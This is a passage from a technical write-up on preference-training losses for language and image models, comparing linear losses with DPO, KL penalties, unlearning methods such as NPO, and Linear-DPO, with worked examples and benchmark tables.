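π(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c), and likewise for B and C.

All three logits start at zero, so each response has a probability of one third. The data consist of a single pair in which A is preferred to B. The denominators cancel in log π(A) − log π(B), and the reference gap is zero, so m = a − b. The gradient of the linear loss is −β for a, β for b and zero for c. A step with learning rate λ therefore adds λβ to a, subtracts λβ from b and leaves c alone. After n steps,

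m = 2λβn.

DPO moves the same two logits in the same directions, but multiplies each step by σ(−z). The table uses β = 1 and a learning rate of λ = 0.1 for the linear loss. DPO's learning rate is 0.2, which compensates for σ(−z) starting at ½ and makes the first steps identical.

| Steps | Margin, linear | Margin, DPO | π(A), linear | π(A), DPO | π(C), linear | π(C), DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
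| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.64 | 0.99995 | 0.84 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.05 |

After ten steps the two models are still fairly similar. After a hundred, the linear model almost always answers A, while the DPO model still gives other answers about one time in six. Because the linear loss raises A's logit without limit, the probability of response C also falls almost to zero, even though C appears in no comparison and its logit never changes.

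The linear loss also keeps falling at the same rate long after the model's behaviour has stopped changing. By step 100, the log-probability of A can rise by only another 0.00005 nats, so practically all further growth in the margin comes from making B less likely. The extra steps do no harm in this model because there is nothing else for them to affect, but in a language model all responses share the same parameters, so further updates can change answers to unrelated prompts.

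Because a language model's responses share parameters, training can also lower the probability of the chosen response. This cannot happen in the three-response model, where each small step changes the chosen response's log π(A) by about λβ[1 − π(A) + π(B)], which is always positive.

The margin grows in proportion to the number of steps when it is a linear function of the parameters. If it is instead a product of two trained numbers, m = u·v, the gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so each makes the other grow faster and both grow exponentially. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a simplified classifier in *On the Dynamics Under the Unhinged Loss and Beyond*. They treated the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as free variables and trained them together with the final layer's weights. Without regularisation, both grew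 exponentially with the accumulated learning rate, which they judged nearly unbearable for practical training. When they held the final weights fixed, the outputs grew only in proportion to the accumulated learning rate.

A language model's logits are also products of hidden-layer outputs and final-layer weights, so it could show the faster growth too. The classifier is too simple to predict how fast, because hidden-layer outputs in a real model can't vary freely. Even so, the straight-line growth in the table is better treated as a mild case than a worst case.

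### Why equal weights give an average

The three-response model can also be trained on three pairs: A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. Tang and colleagues use this dataset to show how different losses regularise. Under the linear loss, each pass pushes A's logit up twice and C's down twice. B's logit gets one push in each direction, and these cancel. Each logit therefore moves in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses.

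The same holds when responses have features in place of individual logits. Describe each response by a list of numbers φ(x, y), and let a weight vector v adjust the reference model, so that π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(v·φ(x, y)). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses DPO with this model. The normalising sums cancel within each pair, leaving

m = v·δ, where δ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

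If v starts at zero, each step of the linear loss adds λβ times the mean of δ, so after n steps v is nλβ times that mean. The first step sets the direction of v, and later steps only make it longer. DPO's first step points in the same direction, but its later steps change direction as the weights of different pairs diverge.

The first DPO update is an average, so mixing two sources of rejected responses mixes their contributions to it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* tested whether a similar pattern appears after full DPO training, using a 14-billion-parameter student learning to write code. As the share of rejected responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0 to 100%, with the rest coming from a model of the student's own size, the score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. In another test, using rejected responses reassigned to the wrong prompts still produced better students than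 using gibberish of the same length. Both results would be expected if average differences between good and bad code drive much of the learning. They are weak evidence for the linear picture, since the theory's error grows with the square of the total step size and a rising score would also fit other explanations.

Van Rooyen and colleagues worked out where the linear loss ends up when something limits the size of the weights. They studied classification, in which each example has features Φ(X) and a label Y of +1 or −1. For preference pairs, δ plays the role of Y·Φ(X). Adding a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector w gives the objective

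1 − w·μ + (λ/2)‖w‖², where μ is the average of Y·Φ(X).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, no longer the learning rate. The data enter only through μ. Setting the gradient, −μ + λw, to zero gives

w = μ/λ.

When the two classes are equally common, μ is half the difference between their average feature vectors. The resulting classifier scores a new example by its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones. Changing λ rescales every score without changing its sign, so it doesn't affect which class the classifier picks. A hard limit on the length of w gives w the same direction.

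A linear loss moves the model in the average direction of the pairs' vectors because it gives each pair a constant weight. Each pair contributes the same vector at every step, regardless of the margins already reached, and the sum of these vectors points in the same direction as their mean. With a log-sigmoid loss, a pair's weight falls as its margin grows, so the pairs that the average direction gets wrong have more influence.

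In an example with five pairs, each response has two features, detail and accuracy. In four pairs, the chosen response is more detailed but slightly less accurate, with δ = (2, −1). In the fifth, it is less detailed but much more accurate, with δ = (−1, 3). The mean of δ is (1.4, −0.2), so a model trained with the linear loss learns to reward detail and slightly penalise accuracy. It ranks the fifth pair incorrectly, with a score of −1.4 − 0.6 = −2, and more training makes that score more negative. Yet the weights (1, 1) would rank all five pairs correctly.

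DPO makes the same mistake at first. The four similar pairs soon reach positive margins and lose weight, while the fifth pair's margin turns negative and its weight grows. Once the fifth pair has twice the weight of each of the others, its margin starts to rise. According to Zhou and colleagues, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with losses of this kind on separable data tends towards the direction that maximizes the smallest margin. For the five pairs, that direction is (0.8, 0.6), which rewards both features.

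### The link to strong regularisation

Several other losses also produce the average when a strong penalty keeps the weights small. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved this first for the hinge loss with a squared penalty, which is the objective of a soft-margin support vector machine. If λ is at least R², where R is the length of the longest feature vector, the support vector machine and the linear loss have exactly the same solution.

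The mean μ cannot be longer than R, so the linear solution μ/λ is at most R/λ long, and no example can score above R²/λ. This bound is at most 1 when λ is at least R². The hinge loss is flat only above 1, so at the linear solution every example lies on its sloping part, where the two losses are identical. In the five-pair example R² is 10, so a support vector machine with λ of 10 or more would also misrank the fifth pair.

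For smooth losses such as the log-sigmoid, the match is approximate. The direction of the solution approaches that of μ as λ grows, because a strong penalty keeps all scores near zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line. DPO is nearly linear at the start of training for the same reason. A short run or a low learning rate can also keep margins small, so a brief DPO run may stay close to the average even without an explicit penalty.

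Nishimori and colleagues connect this older work to preference training by listing the unhinged loss among the losses that can replace the log-sigmoid on DPO's margin. But the difference-of-means formula is exact only when the features are fixed. In a language model, the natural features are the gradients of the log-probabilities, which change as training updates the parameters. Under plain gradient descent, the first step still follows the difference of means exactly, but later steps deviate from it.

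Averaging loses more accuracy on some datasets than on others. Van Rooyen and colleagues found that, with correct labels, the linear loss matched the hinge loss on some standard datasets, but on one its error rate was 19%, against 5% for the hinge loss. One weakness of an average is that it ignores how features vary together. The squared loss corrects for this by adding λ times the identity matrix to the matrix of average feature products, then multiplying μ by the inverse of the sum. On the five pairs, with no penalty (λ = 0), the correction changes (1.4, −0.2) to (0.8, 0.6), which fits every pair's target exactly.

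## What keeps a linear loss from diverging

The average direction gives a definite end point only if something limits how far the model moves along it. Without a limit, the loss can keep falling even if the chosen response never becomes likely. Suppose again that there are three possible responses, A, B and C, that A is preferred to B, and that the reference model gives A and B equal probability. One trained model answers A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, so its margin is log 98, or 4.6. A second answers A 1% of the time, B once in ten billion times and C otherwise. Its margin is 18.4, so its linear loss is lower by 13.8 at β = 1, although it almost always gives a response that nobody rated. The log-sigmoid loss is also lower for the second model, but only by 0.01.

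A single token can greatly increase the margin, even in a long response. If the probability of one token in the rejected response falls from 10% to 10⁻²⁰, that token alone adds 44 nats to the margin. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can cause this drop by lowering the token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. The other tokens need not make sense in that position.

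### Why the downward push never fades

In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the logarithm makes models collapse when trained on the linear loss, which is the plain difference of log-likelihoods. If a token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. This slope shrinks as training raises p but grows towards 1 as training lowers p, so a fall in probability strengthens the push to lower it further. They cite Rafailov and colleagues for the collapse itself, and their main comparison does not include the linear loss.

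The acceleration is weaker than the argument suggests. The push on a rejected token can at most double if the token starts at 50% probability, and can rise by only 11% if it starts at 10%. It matters more that this push never fades, while the push on the chosen response does.

Their alternative, the Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss, makes the push fade in both directions. Leaving out a division by response length, its size is

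1 − p, if p is at or above the reference probability p_ref, and

p · (1 − p_ref)/p_ref, if p is below it.

For a rejected token that starts at 20%, both losses start with a push of 0.8. When the token's probability has fallen to 1%, the push is 0.99 under the plain loss and 0.04 under BNF. In a model with free logits, 1/p under BNF then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so log p falls only logarithmically, though it has no lower limit. The same formula applies to chosen tokens, so a chosen token that has fallen below its reference probability gets a weaker push back up.

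Mao and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows each model's chat quality, measured by length-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, chat | Llama-3-8B, maths | Mistral-7B, chat | Mistral-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.9% | 78.5% | 19.2% | 42.7% |
| BNF | 54.8% | 77.0% | 35.2% | 39.7% |
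| DPO | 60.4% | 70.5% | 29.8% | 42.2% |
| SimPO | 52.2% | 56.6% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 49.1% | 66.6% | 28.9% | 43.6% |

On Llama, BNF kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but had somewhat worse chat quality than DPO. The pattern reversed on Mistral, so the results don't show that BNF generally does less damage to reasoning than DPO.

The paper more usefully explains that DPO can collapse on mathematical data because two solutions to the same problem often differ by a few tokens, which keeps the margin small. In its example, the model gives the right token a probability of 80% and the wrong one 5%, a log-probability gap of 2.8 nats (the paper's figure of 1.2 is a base-10 logarithm). If the reference model gave both tokens equal probability, the DPO weight at β = 0.1 is still 0.43, so on such pairs DPO remains close to a linear loss even after the model has learned the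 answer.

### Gradient ascent and unlearning

The best-documented collapses come from unlearning, where developers try to remove particular texts from a trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, minimises log π(y|x) on the texts to forget. This is the rejected half of a linear loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced it with the rejected half of DPO's loss:

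(2/β) · log[1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β].

In Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the gradient weight is 2σ(−βd) when the text's log-probability has dropped by d nats. The weight starts at 1, the constant weight of gradient ascent, and shrinks as d grows. As β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, just as DPO becomes a linear loss.

Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent diverges faster than NPO in logistic regression when the examples are nearly perpendicular and there are no more of them than dimensions. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

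They also tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They measured forget quality as the p-value from a comparison with a model never trained on the deleted authors, and counted values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. At 5%, only NPO and its variants passed 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss, which is ordinary likelihood training on the texts to keep, passed 0.05 while keeping the model useful.

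*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later qualified this success by comparing the methods on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books. In the table, NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss, and the last two columns score knowledge the model should have kept.

| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
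| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Retrained without the texts | 1.00 | 0.62 | 53.8 | 74.5 |

NPO avoided total collapse, but on the books task the model still lost almost two thirds of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Fan, Liu and colleagues found that NPO's gradient weights stay near 1 during the first epoch, so it acts like gradient ascent while much of the damage occurs. Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the text.

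A loss whose gradient shrinks during training also takes longer to work. *UPCORE* (2025) reports that NPO needed many more epochs than gradient ascent to forget the same material, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO unlearned less but did less harm to the rest of the model.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) brought these losses back to preference training. It penalized the reference model's most likely answer, but only while the trained model ranked the pair wrongly. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.8% for DPO alone, 46.4% with a SimNPO penalty and 43.9% with an NPO penalty. An older penalty, −log(1 − p) on each token, gave 41.4%. All three penalties fade as the answer becomes unlikely, so the experiment gives no evidence for a constant push.

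Unlearning by gradient ascent shows how a linear loss can fail, but it probably overstates how quickly a linear preference loss would. Gradient ascent only lowers the probability of the text it trains on. A preference loss also raises the probability of the chosen response, and the two effects partly cancel on whatever the chosen and rejected responses share, such as grammar and topic.

### Which KL penalty sets a floor

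A KL penalty for moving away from the reference model bounds the objective of a linear loss only if it uses forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). RLHF normally uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses these standard names for the two directions.

To see why, take one prompt and let a(y) be the share of its pairs in which response y is chosen, minus the share in which it is rejected. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected response, so the values of a(y) sum to zero. The average margin is Σ a(y) log π(y) plus a constant. Subtract λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), where λ is the strength of the penalty relative to β, and training maximises

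Σ [a(y) + λπ_ref(y)] · log π(y) + constant.

This has the form of a log-likelihood with the brackets as counts. If every bracket is positive, the best π is proportional to them. They sum to λ, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) + a(y)/λ.

If a bracket is negative, the objective still grows without limit as π(y) goes to zero. The penalty therefore prevents this only when λ > −a(y)/π_ref(y) for every response y.

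Suppose π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for responses A, B and C, and raters choose A over C in seven of ten comparisons. Then a = (0.4, 0, −0.4). At λ = 4 the brackets are 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, and dividing by 4 gives π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| λ | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Below 2 | no optimum | no optimum | falls towards 0 |

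The probability of the unrated response B stays exactly the same. Without a penalty, an unrated response lost nearly all of its probability within a hundred steps.

Reverse KL multiplies each log-ratio by π(y), so a response's contribution vanishes as its probability goes to zero. In this example, KL(π ‖ π_ref) cannot exceed log(1/0.2), or about 1.6, so the penalty at λ = 4 is at most 6.4. Lowering π(C) from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ improves the linear term by 17.5. The linear term keeps improving without limit as π(C) falls further, so no value of λ keeps the loss from diverging.

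A strong reverse penalty can still hold the model at a local optimum. Starting from the reference model and taking small steps, gradient ascent on the penalised objective settles near (0.55, 0.30, 0.14) at λ = 8. At λ = 4 there is no such optimum, because the penalty's pull on C's logit is proportional to π(C) and becomes too weak to balance the linear loss's push as π(C) falls.

Estimating reverse KL also takes a lot of computation in this setting. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient is an average over the model's own samples, so training would have to generate text, and a response that has become rare would almost never appear in that text. RLHF avoids the divergence because it also averages the reward over the model's own samples, so a response that the model rarely gives has hardly any effect on the objective.

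Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, trained models with a linear objective and forward KL. Writing ω for the weight of the penalty, they maximise

α · [average log π of accepted responses] − (1 − α) · [average log π of rejected responses] − ω · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

At α = ½, the first two terms are half the average gap of the linear loss. The condition given for stable learning from rejected responses is ω > 1 − α. The bracket formula gives the same condition if the rejected responses are distributed like samples from the reference model. If some response is twice as common among the rejected responses as in the reference model's output, ω may have to be twice as large.

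Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiments fit the theory reasonably well. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejected actions alone required ω above 1, while learning from accepted actions alone worked across the whole range from 0 to 2. With both kinds of feedback, ω had to exceed 0.5 for the best results. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts, where the method was competitive with DPO. The penalty guards against collapse but does little about a faulty reward model. Using both kinds of feedback led to the fastest learning but also the fastest exploitation of the reward model's flaws, and quality as judged by GPT-4 dropped partway through training.

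A forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee varied answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for expected reward with this penalty. Every strategy keeps a positive probability, but the best one can take nearly all the probability. If the reference model gives the best strategy 50%, a reward advantage of ten times the penalty's weight raises its probability to at least 95%.

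### Why the floor fails for long texts

The condition on λ depends on the reference probability of a whole response, which is tiny for a long text. The rejected response in the earlier worked example had a log-probability of −115 under the reference model (a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰). If this response appears in the prompt's only pair, a(y) = −1 and λ must exceed 9 × 10⁴⁹. At that strength, the chosen response can gain at most about 10⁻⁵⁰ in probability, so the model effectively doesn't change. With any smaller λ, the objective is again unbounded. Estimating the penalty from samples makes the problem worse, because the reference model would never produce that exact text in any feasible number of tries.

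Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead compute the KL divergence exactly for each token, over the whole vocabulary, and sum the results. The λ needed at a position in the rejected response then depends on the reference probability of that one token. For a single pair, a λ of 5 is enough if that probability is 20%, but λ must be 1,000 if it is 0.1%. The probability of tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model can therefore still collapse at any ordinary λ. Rejected responses written by another model are likely to contain such tokens.

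The formula assumes that each probability can change independently. In a real network, a penalty on ordinary text also limits changes to the parameters that produce the rejected text, so a moderate λ may work better than calculated here. However, the penalty requires running the reference model during training, which a linear loss otherwise avoids.

### Cheaper limits

Limiting the size of the parameters bounds the loss, since a network with bounded weights has bounded logits. The usual weight decay is far too loose a limit. At each step, AdamW moves a weight by up to about one learning rate, while a decay of 0.01 shrinks it by 0.01 times the learning rate times the weight. The two balance only when the weight reaches about 100, far above normal values. Zhang and colleagues used this decay, and gradient ascent still collapsed. A tighter limit on the distance from the starting model would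 work, but it would restrain useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The simplest way to limit divergence is to stop training early. With Adam, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ move no parameter by much more than 0.0005. However, this bound doesn't depend on how well the model has learned the preferences, and the right stopping point varied unpredictably across Zhang and colleagues' unlearning tasks.

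Gradient clipping caps the length of each step but not the number of steps, so drift can still grow linearly with the number of steps. Clipping the log-probability of rejected tokens at a chosen floor does bound the loss, because the loss ignores any further fall. But once a token's log-probability is below the floor, nothing pulls it back up, and updates from other pairs can push it lower. Linear-DPO clips the gradient weight and also updates the reference model.

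Adding a likelihood term, −c · log π(y⁺|x), addresses the chosen response. The combined loss is

−(β + c) · log π(y⁺|x) + β · log π(y⁻|x) + constant,

which still goes to minus infinity as the rejected response vanishes. The term only changes the exchange rate. With c = β, each nat lost on the chosen response now needs a fall of two nats on the rejected one to pay for it, where one was enough before. This matches the unlearning results for gradient ascent with a retain loss, which preserved much of the model's utility on TOFU and almost none of the retained knowledge on MUSE Books.

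The term can also outweigh the preference signal. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 10% of the authors, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. Mao and colleagues note that likelihood terms prevent collapse on mathematical data but are associated with weaker results on chat benchmarks.

### Cutting the push at a target

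The hinge loss in SLiC-HF is linear in the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses until that gap reaches a target δ, after which the loss and its gradient are zero. RePO (ReLU-based Preference Optimization, 2025) applies a hinge to SimPO's length-normalised gap. RePO's loss is the limit of SimPO's loss divided by β as β grows, so only the target needs tuning.

A hinge loss needs a target greater than the starting margin. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho analyses a hinge whose target is only the reference model's own gap. Written in terms of the margin m, this loss is max(0, −m). Every margin starts at zero, so the loss does too, and the model learns almost nothing. Cho adds that ordinary DPO would also learn very little at first, but this is wrong because DPO's gradient weight at m = 0 is ½.

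A hinge with a positive target has a different drawback, which is that all pairs get the same target, including near-duplicates that can hardly reach it and obvious pairs that could go well beyond it. Pairs past the target no longer contribute to training, though this did little harm in the ξ-DPO experiments. Tang and colleagues found that, at large β, models trained with a hinge ended up closer to the reference model than those trained with the log-sigmoid loss, but further from it than those trained with the squared loss.

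A hinge also does not keep the chosen response probable. If δ = 2, a model that gives A 1% and B 0.1% has met the target because the gap is 2.3 nats, yet 98.9% of its answers are neither A nor B. The likelihood term in SLiC-HF partly offsets this problem. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, SLiC-HF trailed DPO in chat quality by 11 points on Llama and one point on Mistral, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the hinge and the likelihood term.

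### SLIME: a limit on each side

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine several of these limits in a loss with three parts and no reference model:

1. −0.1 · log π(y⁺|x), a likelihood term for the chosen response.
2. 0.1 · softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, averaged over the tokens of the rejected response, where p is a token's probability and softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t). This penalises rejected tokens that become too unlikely.
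3. max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)), where Δ is the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. This is a hinge multiplied by a soft gate.

None of the parts can be negative, so the loss has a lower bound. The third part starts out close to a linear loss. Its gradient weight is 1.19 at Δ = 0 and 1.21 at Δ = 0.5, then falls to 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 0.22 just below the cut-off at Δ = 1.5, where it drops to zero.

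The paper's method section defines Δ with total log-probabilities, but its appendix uses averages per token. A gap of 1.5 nats is small for a whole response but very large for a per-token average. With the per-token version, the second part cancels the initial downward push when a rejected token's probability is about 1.6%, so it does set a floor. However, this floor doesn't depend on the token's original probability. If the original model gave the token a probability of 0.1%, the upward push is almost three times the downward one, and training makes the rejected token more likely.

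Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on part of UltraFeedback and ran preference training on the rest. SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench for all three, by 0.6 to 1.0 points out of 10. On Arena-Hard, its leads on Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B were within the margin of error, and on Llama3.2-3B it scored 9.7 against DPO's 11.1. Each baseline used one fixed setting for all three models, which may have lowered some of the baselines' scores.

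They then removed one component at a time on Gemma3-4B.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the chosen-response term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the rejected-token term | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft gate | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hinge | 5.90 | 12.4 |

The chosen-response term clearly matters most. The evidence for the rejected-token term is much weaker, because changing its exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.66, below the score without the term. Exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2 gave 5.70, 5.86 and 5.76. This erratic pattern suggests that differences of about 0.2 are noise, which is plausible for a benchmark of 80 questions and one random seed.

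## Direct comparisons of loss shapes when pairs are plentiful

With tens of thousands of pairs, a model has less chance to memorise individual labels, so the shape of the loss should affect the result more. In one of the largest experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues (*Linear-DPO*, 2026) trained image-generation models on up to 851,293 human preferences. They argued that DPO's gradient fades too soon for these models. Their method does not use a linear loss, despite its name.

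### A margin made of denoising errors

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to an image by minimising the squared error. Flow-matching models work similarly but predict a velocity, the direction from the image towards the noise. Both kinds need a lot of computation to find the probability of a finished image, so the log-probabilities in the usual margin are not available.

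Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses prediction errors instead. Write e for the squared error on a noisy copy of an image, with + for the chosen image and − for the rejected one. The margin becomes

m = (e⁺_ref − e⁺) − (e⁻_ref − e⁻).

The margin m is the trained model's improvement over the reference model on the chosen image, minus its improvement on the rejected one. The scaled margin is again z = β̄·m, but β̄ includes the number of noise levels (often 1,000) as a factor, so it runs into the hundreds or thousands. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the exact DPO loss. Each training step draws a random noise level, so z for the same pair varies between steps.

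Suppose training lowers the error on the chosen image from 0.120 to 0.118 and raises the error on the rejected one from 0.130 to 0.131. The margin is then 0.003. At β̄ = 250, z is 0.75 and the log-sigmoid weight is 0.32. At β̄ = 2,500, z is 7.5 and the weight is 0.0006, so the pair now has almost no effect on training.

Li and colleagues extended this margin to flow matching. Flow-matching models normally generate images by a deterministic process, which gives no probabilities for individual steps. The researchers rewrote this process as a random one with the same distribution of images at every noise level, and got the same loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

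### The complaint about the sigmoid

They object to Diffusion-DPO mainly because it saturates early, which they consider acceptable for text but not for images. They argue that image quality depends on many small corrections, and that an image can win its comparison while parts of it are still badly drawn. Training then appears to have converged while these defects remain.

They also object to the double role of β̄, which scales the gradient as well as the margin. A large β̄ therefore makes updates both abrupt and large, and they cite learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸ as the usual remedy. Linear-DPO no longer scales the gradient by β̄ and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line. Li and colleagues write the weight as 0.2x + 0.5, where x = −z, so in terms of the scaled margin it is

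w(z) = 0.5 − 0.2z, clipped to lie between η and 1.

The lower limit η, which they set to 0.01, keeps a small push on pairs that the model already ranks well.

### A linear weight, not a linear loss

Integrating the weight gives the shape of the loss. Between z = −2.5 and z = 2.45 it is

ℓ(z) = 0.1(z − 2.5)² + constant,

a squared loss with a target of 2.5. Below −2.5 the loss is a straight line with slope −1, and above 2.45 it is a nearly flat line with slope −0.01. With η = 0 it would be a hinge loss with a rounded corner. Only the small η makes it unbounded below.

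The table compares this weight with DPO's, omitting the factor β̄. The last column uses a gentler slope of 0.1 and a floor of zero, which matter for one of the experiments.

| z | Log-sigmoid | Linear-DPO, slope 0.2 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2.45 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.255 |
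| 3 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0 |

The slope of 0.2 does not address the complaint, because at equal β̄ Linear-DPO mostly saturates sooner than DPO. On well-ranked pairs, Linear-DPO's weight is higher than the log-sigmoid weight up to z ≈ 1.78, but by at most 0.03. It is lower from there to z ≈ 4.6, and at z = 2.45 it is about an eighth of DPO's. Beyond z ≈ 4.6 it is higher again, but both weights are 0.01 or less.

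This can be hard to see in the code, where the loss is the weight times the difference between the two squared errors, with a stop-gradient on the weight. The stop-gradient makes the software treat the weight as a constant during differentiation, so changes in the weight add no term to the gradient. Within a single step, the loss therefore looks linear in the margin. But the code recomputes the weight at every step, so with a fixed reference model, training follows the gradient of the rounded hinge.

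### The moving reference does more than the weight

Linear-DPO also replaces the frozen reference model with a slowly updated one. After each step,

θ_ref ← γ·θ_ref + (1 − γ)·θ,

where θ stands for the trained model's parameters and γ is 0.995 in the best-performing version. This moving average trails the trained model by about 1/(1 − γ) = 200 steps, so z no longer measures all the change since training began. It measures roughly the last 200 steps of it.

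In the simple growth model used earlier for saturation, each step raises z by k·w(z). The table gives the total scaled margin, measured from the original model, after 5,000 steps with k = 0.01.

| Weight | Frozen reference | Moving reference, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 3.9 | about 17 |
| Linear-DPO, slope 0.2 | 2.8 | about 18 |

With a frozen reference, the log-sigmoid weight pushes the pair further than the linear weight does. With a moving reference, the current z settles near 0.7 for both, the weight stays at about a third, and the total margin grows by the same amount at every step, as it would under a linear loss. This steady growth comes from the reference model. The calculation assumes that k is constant, which is not true of real networks, but it shows that the sustained refinement Li and colleagues wanted does not require a linear weight.

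### What Linear-DPO achieved

Li and colleagues trained two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, on the full Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M), a flow-matching model, on 210,008 pairs from a newer dataset, HPDv3, keeping only comparisons between real images and images from strong generators. They scored all results automatically on the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The table's ImageReward and HPSv3 scores come from models trained to predict human preferences.

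| Model | Scorer | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | ImageReward | 0.101 | 0.635 | 0.307 | 0.810 |
| SD1.5 | HPSv3 | 3.710 | 4.726 | 4.375 | 5.252 |
| SDXL | ImageReward | 0.764 | 0.653 | 0.948 | 1.099 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 6.658 | 6.015 | 7.157 | 7.162 |
| SD3-M | ImageReward | 0.963 | 1.093 | 1.022 | 1.081 |
| SD3-M | HPSv3 | 7.167 | 6.972 | 7.785 | 8.217 |

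The improvement on SD1.5 is large, but plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use rejected images, achieves three quarters of Linear-DPO's gain in ImageReward and twice the score of Diffusion-DPO. SD1.5 is a weak model, so it can improve by imitating better images. SDXL already produces better images than many of those in Pick-a-Pic, and fine-tuning makes it worse. In HPSv3, Linear-DPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO on SDXL shrinks to 0.005, and on another set of 1,632 prompts it trails by 0.002. It still leads clearly in ImageReward.

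The comparison on SD3-M is probably the fairest, because Li and colleagues derived the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO themselves and so presumably trained it too. Across all 2,532 test prompts, Linear-DPO beat this version 64% of the time according to HPSv3, 57% according to PickScore and 50% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. HPSv3 comes from the same project as the training data, so it may favour models trained on that data, but both methods had this advantage. Li and colleagues state that no preference method designed for flow matching existed to compare with, but *PC-Flow* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) describes one.

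The size of the SD3-M lead is also unclear. On the 400 HPDv2 prompts, Diffusion-DPO's HPSv3 score is 12.84 in one table and 13.27 in another, although the scores for fine-tuning and Linear-DPO match. Linear-DPO, at 13.62, therefore leads by either 0.78 or 0.35. Varying β̄ between 100 and 2,000 changed Linear-DPO's score by 0.53. The choice of training data mattered more. Linear-DPO scored 11.84 on SD3-M when trained on Pick-a-Pic, below the original model's 12.18.

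### What the ablations isolate

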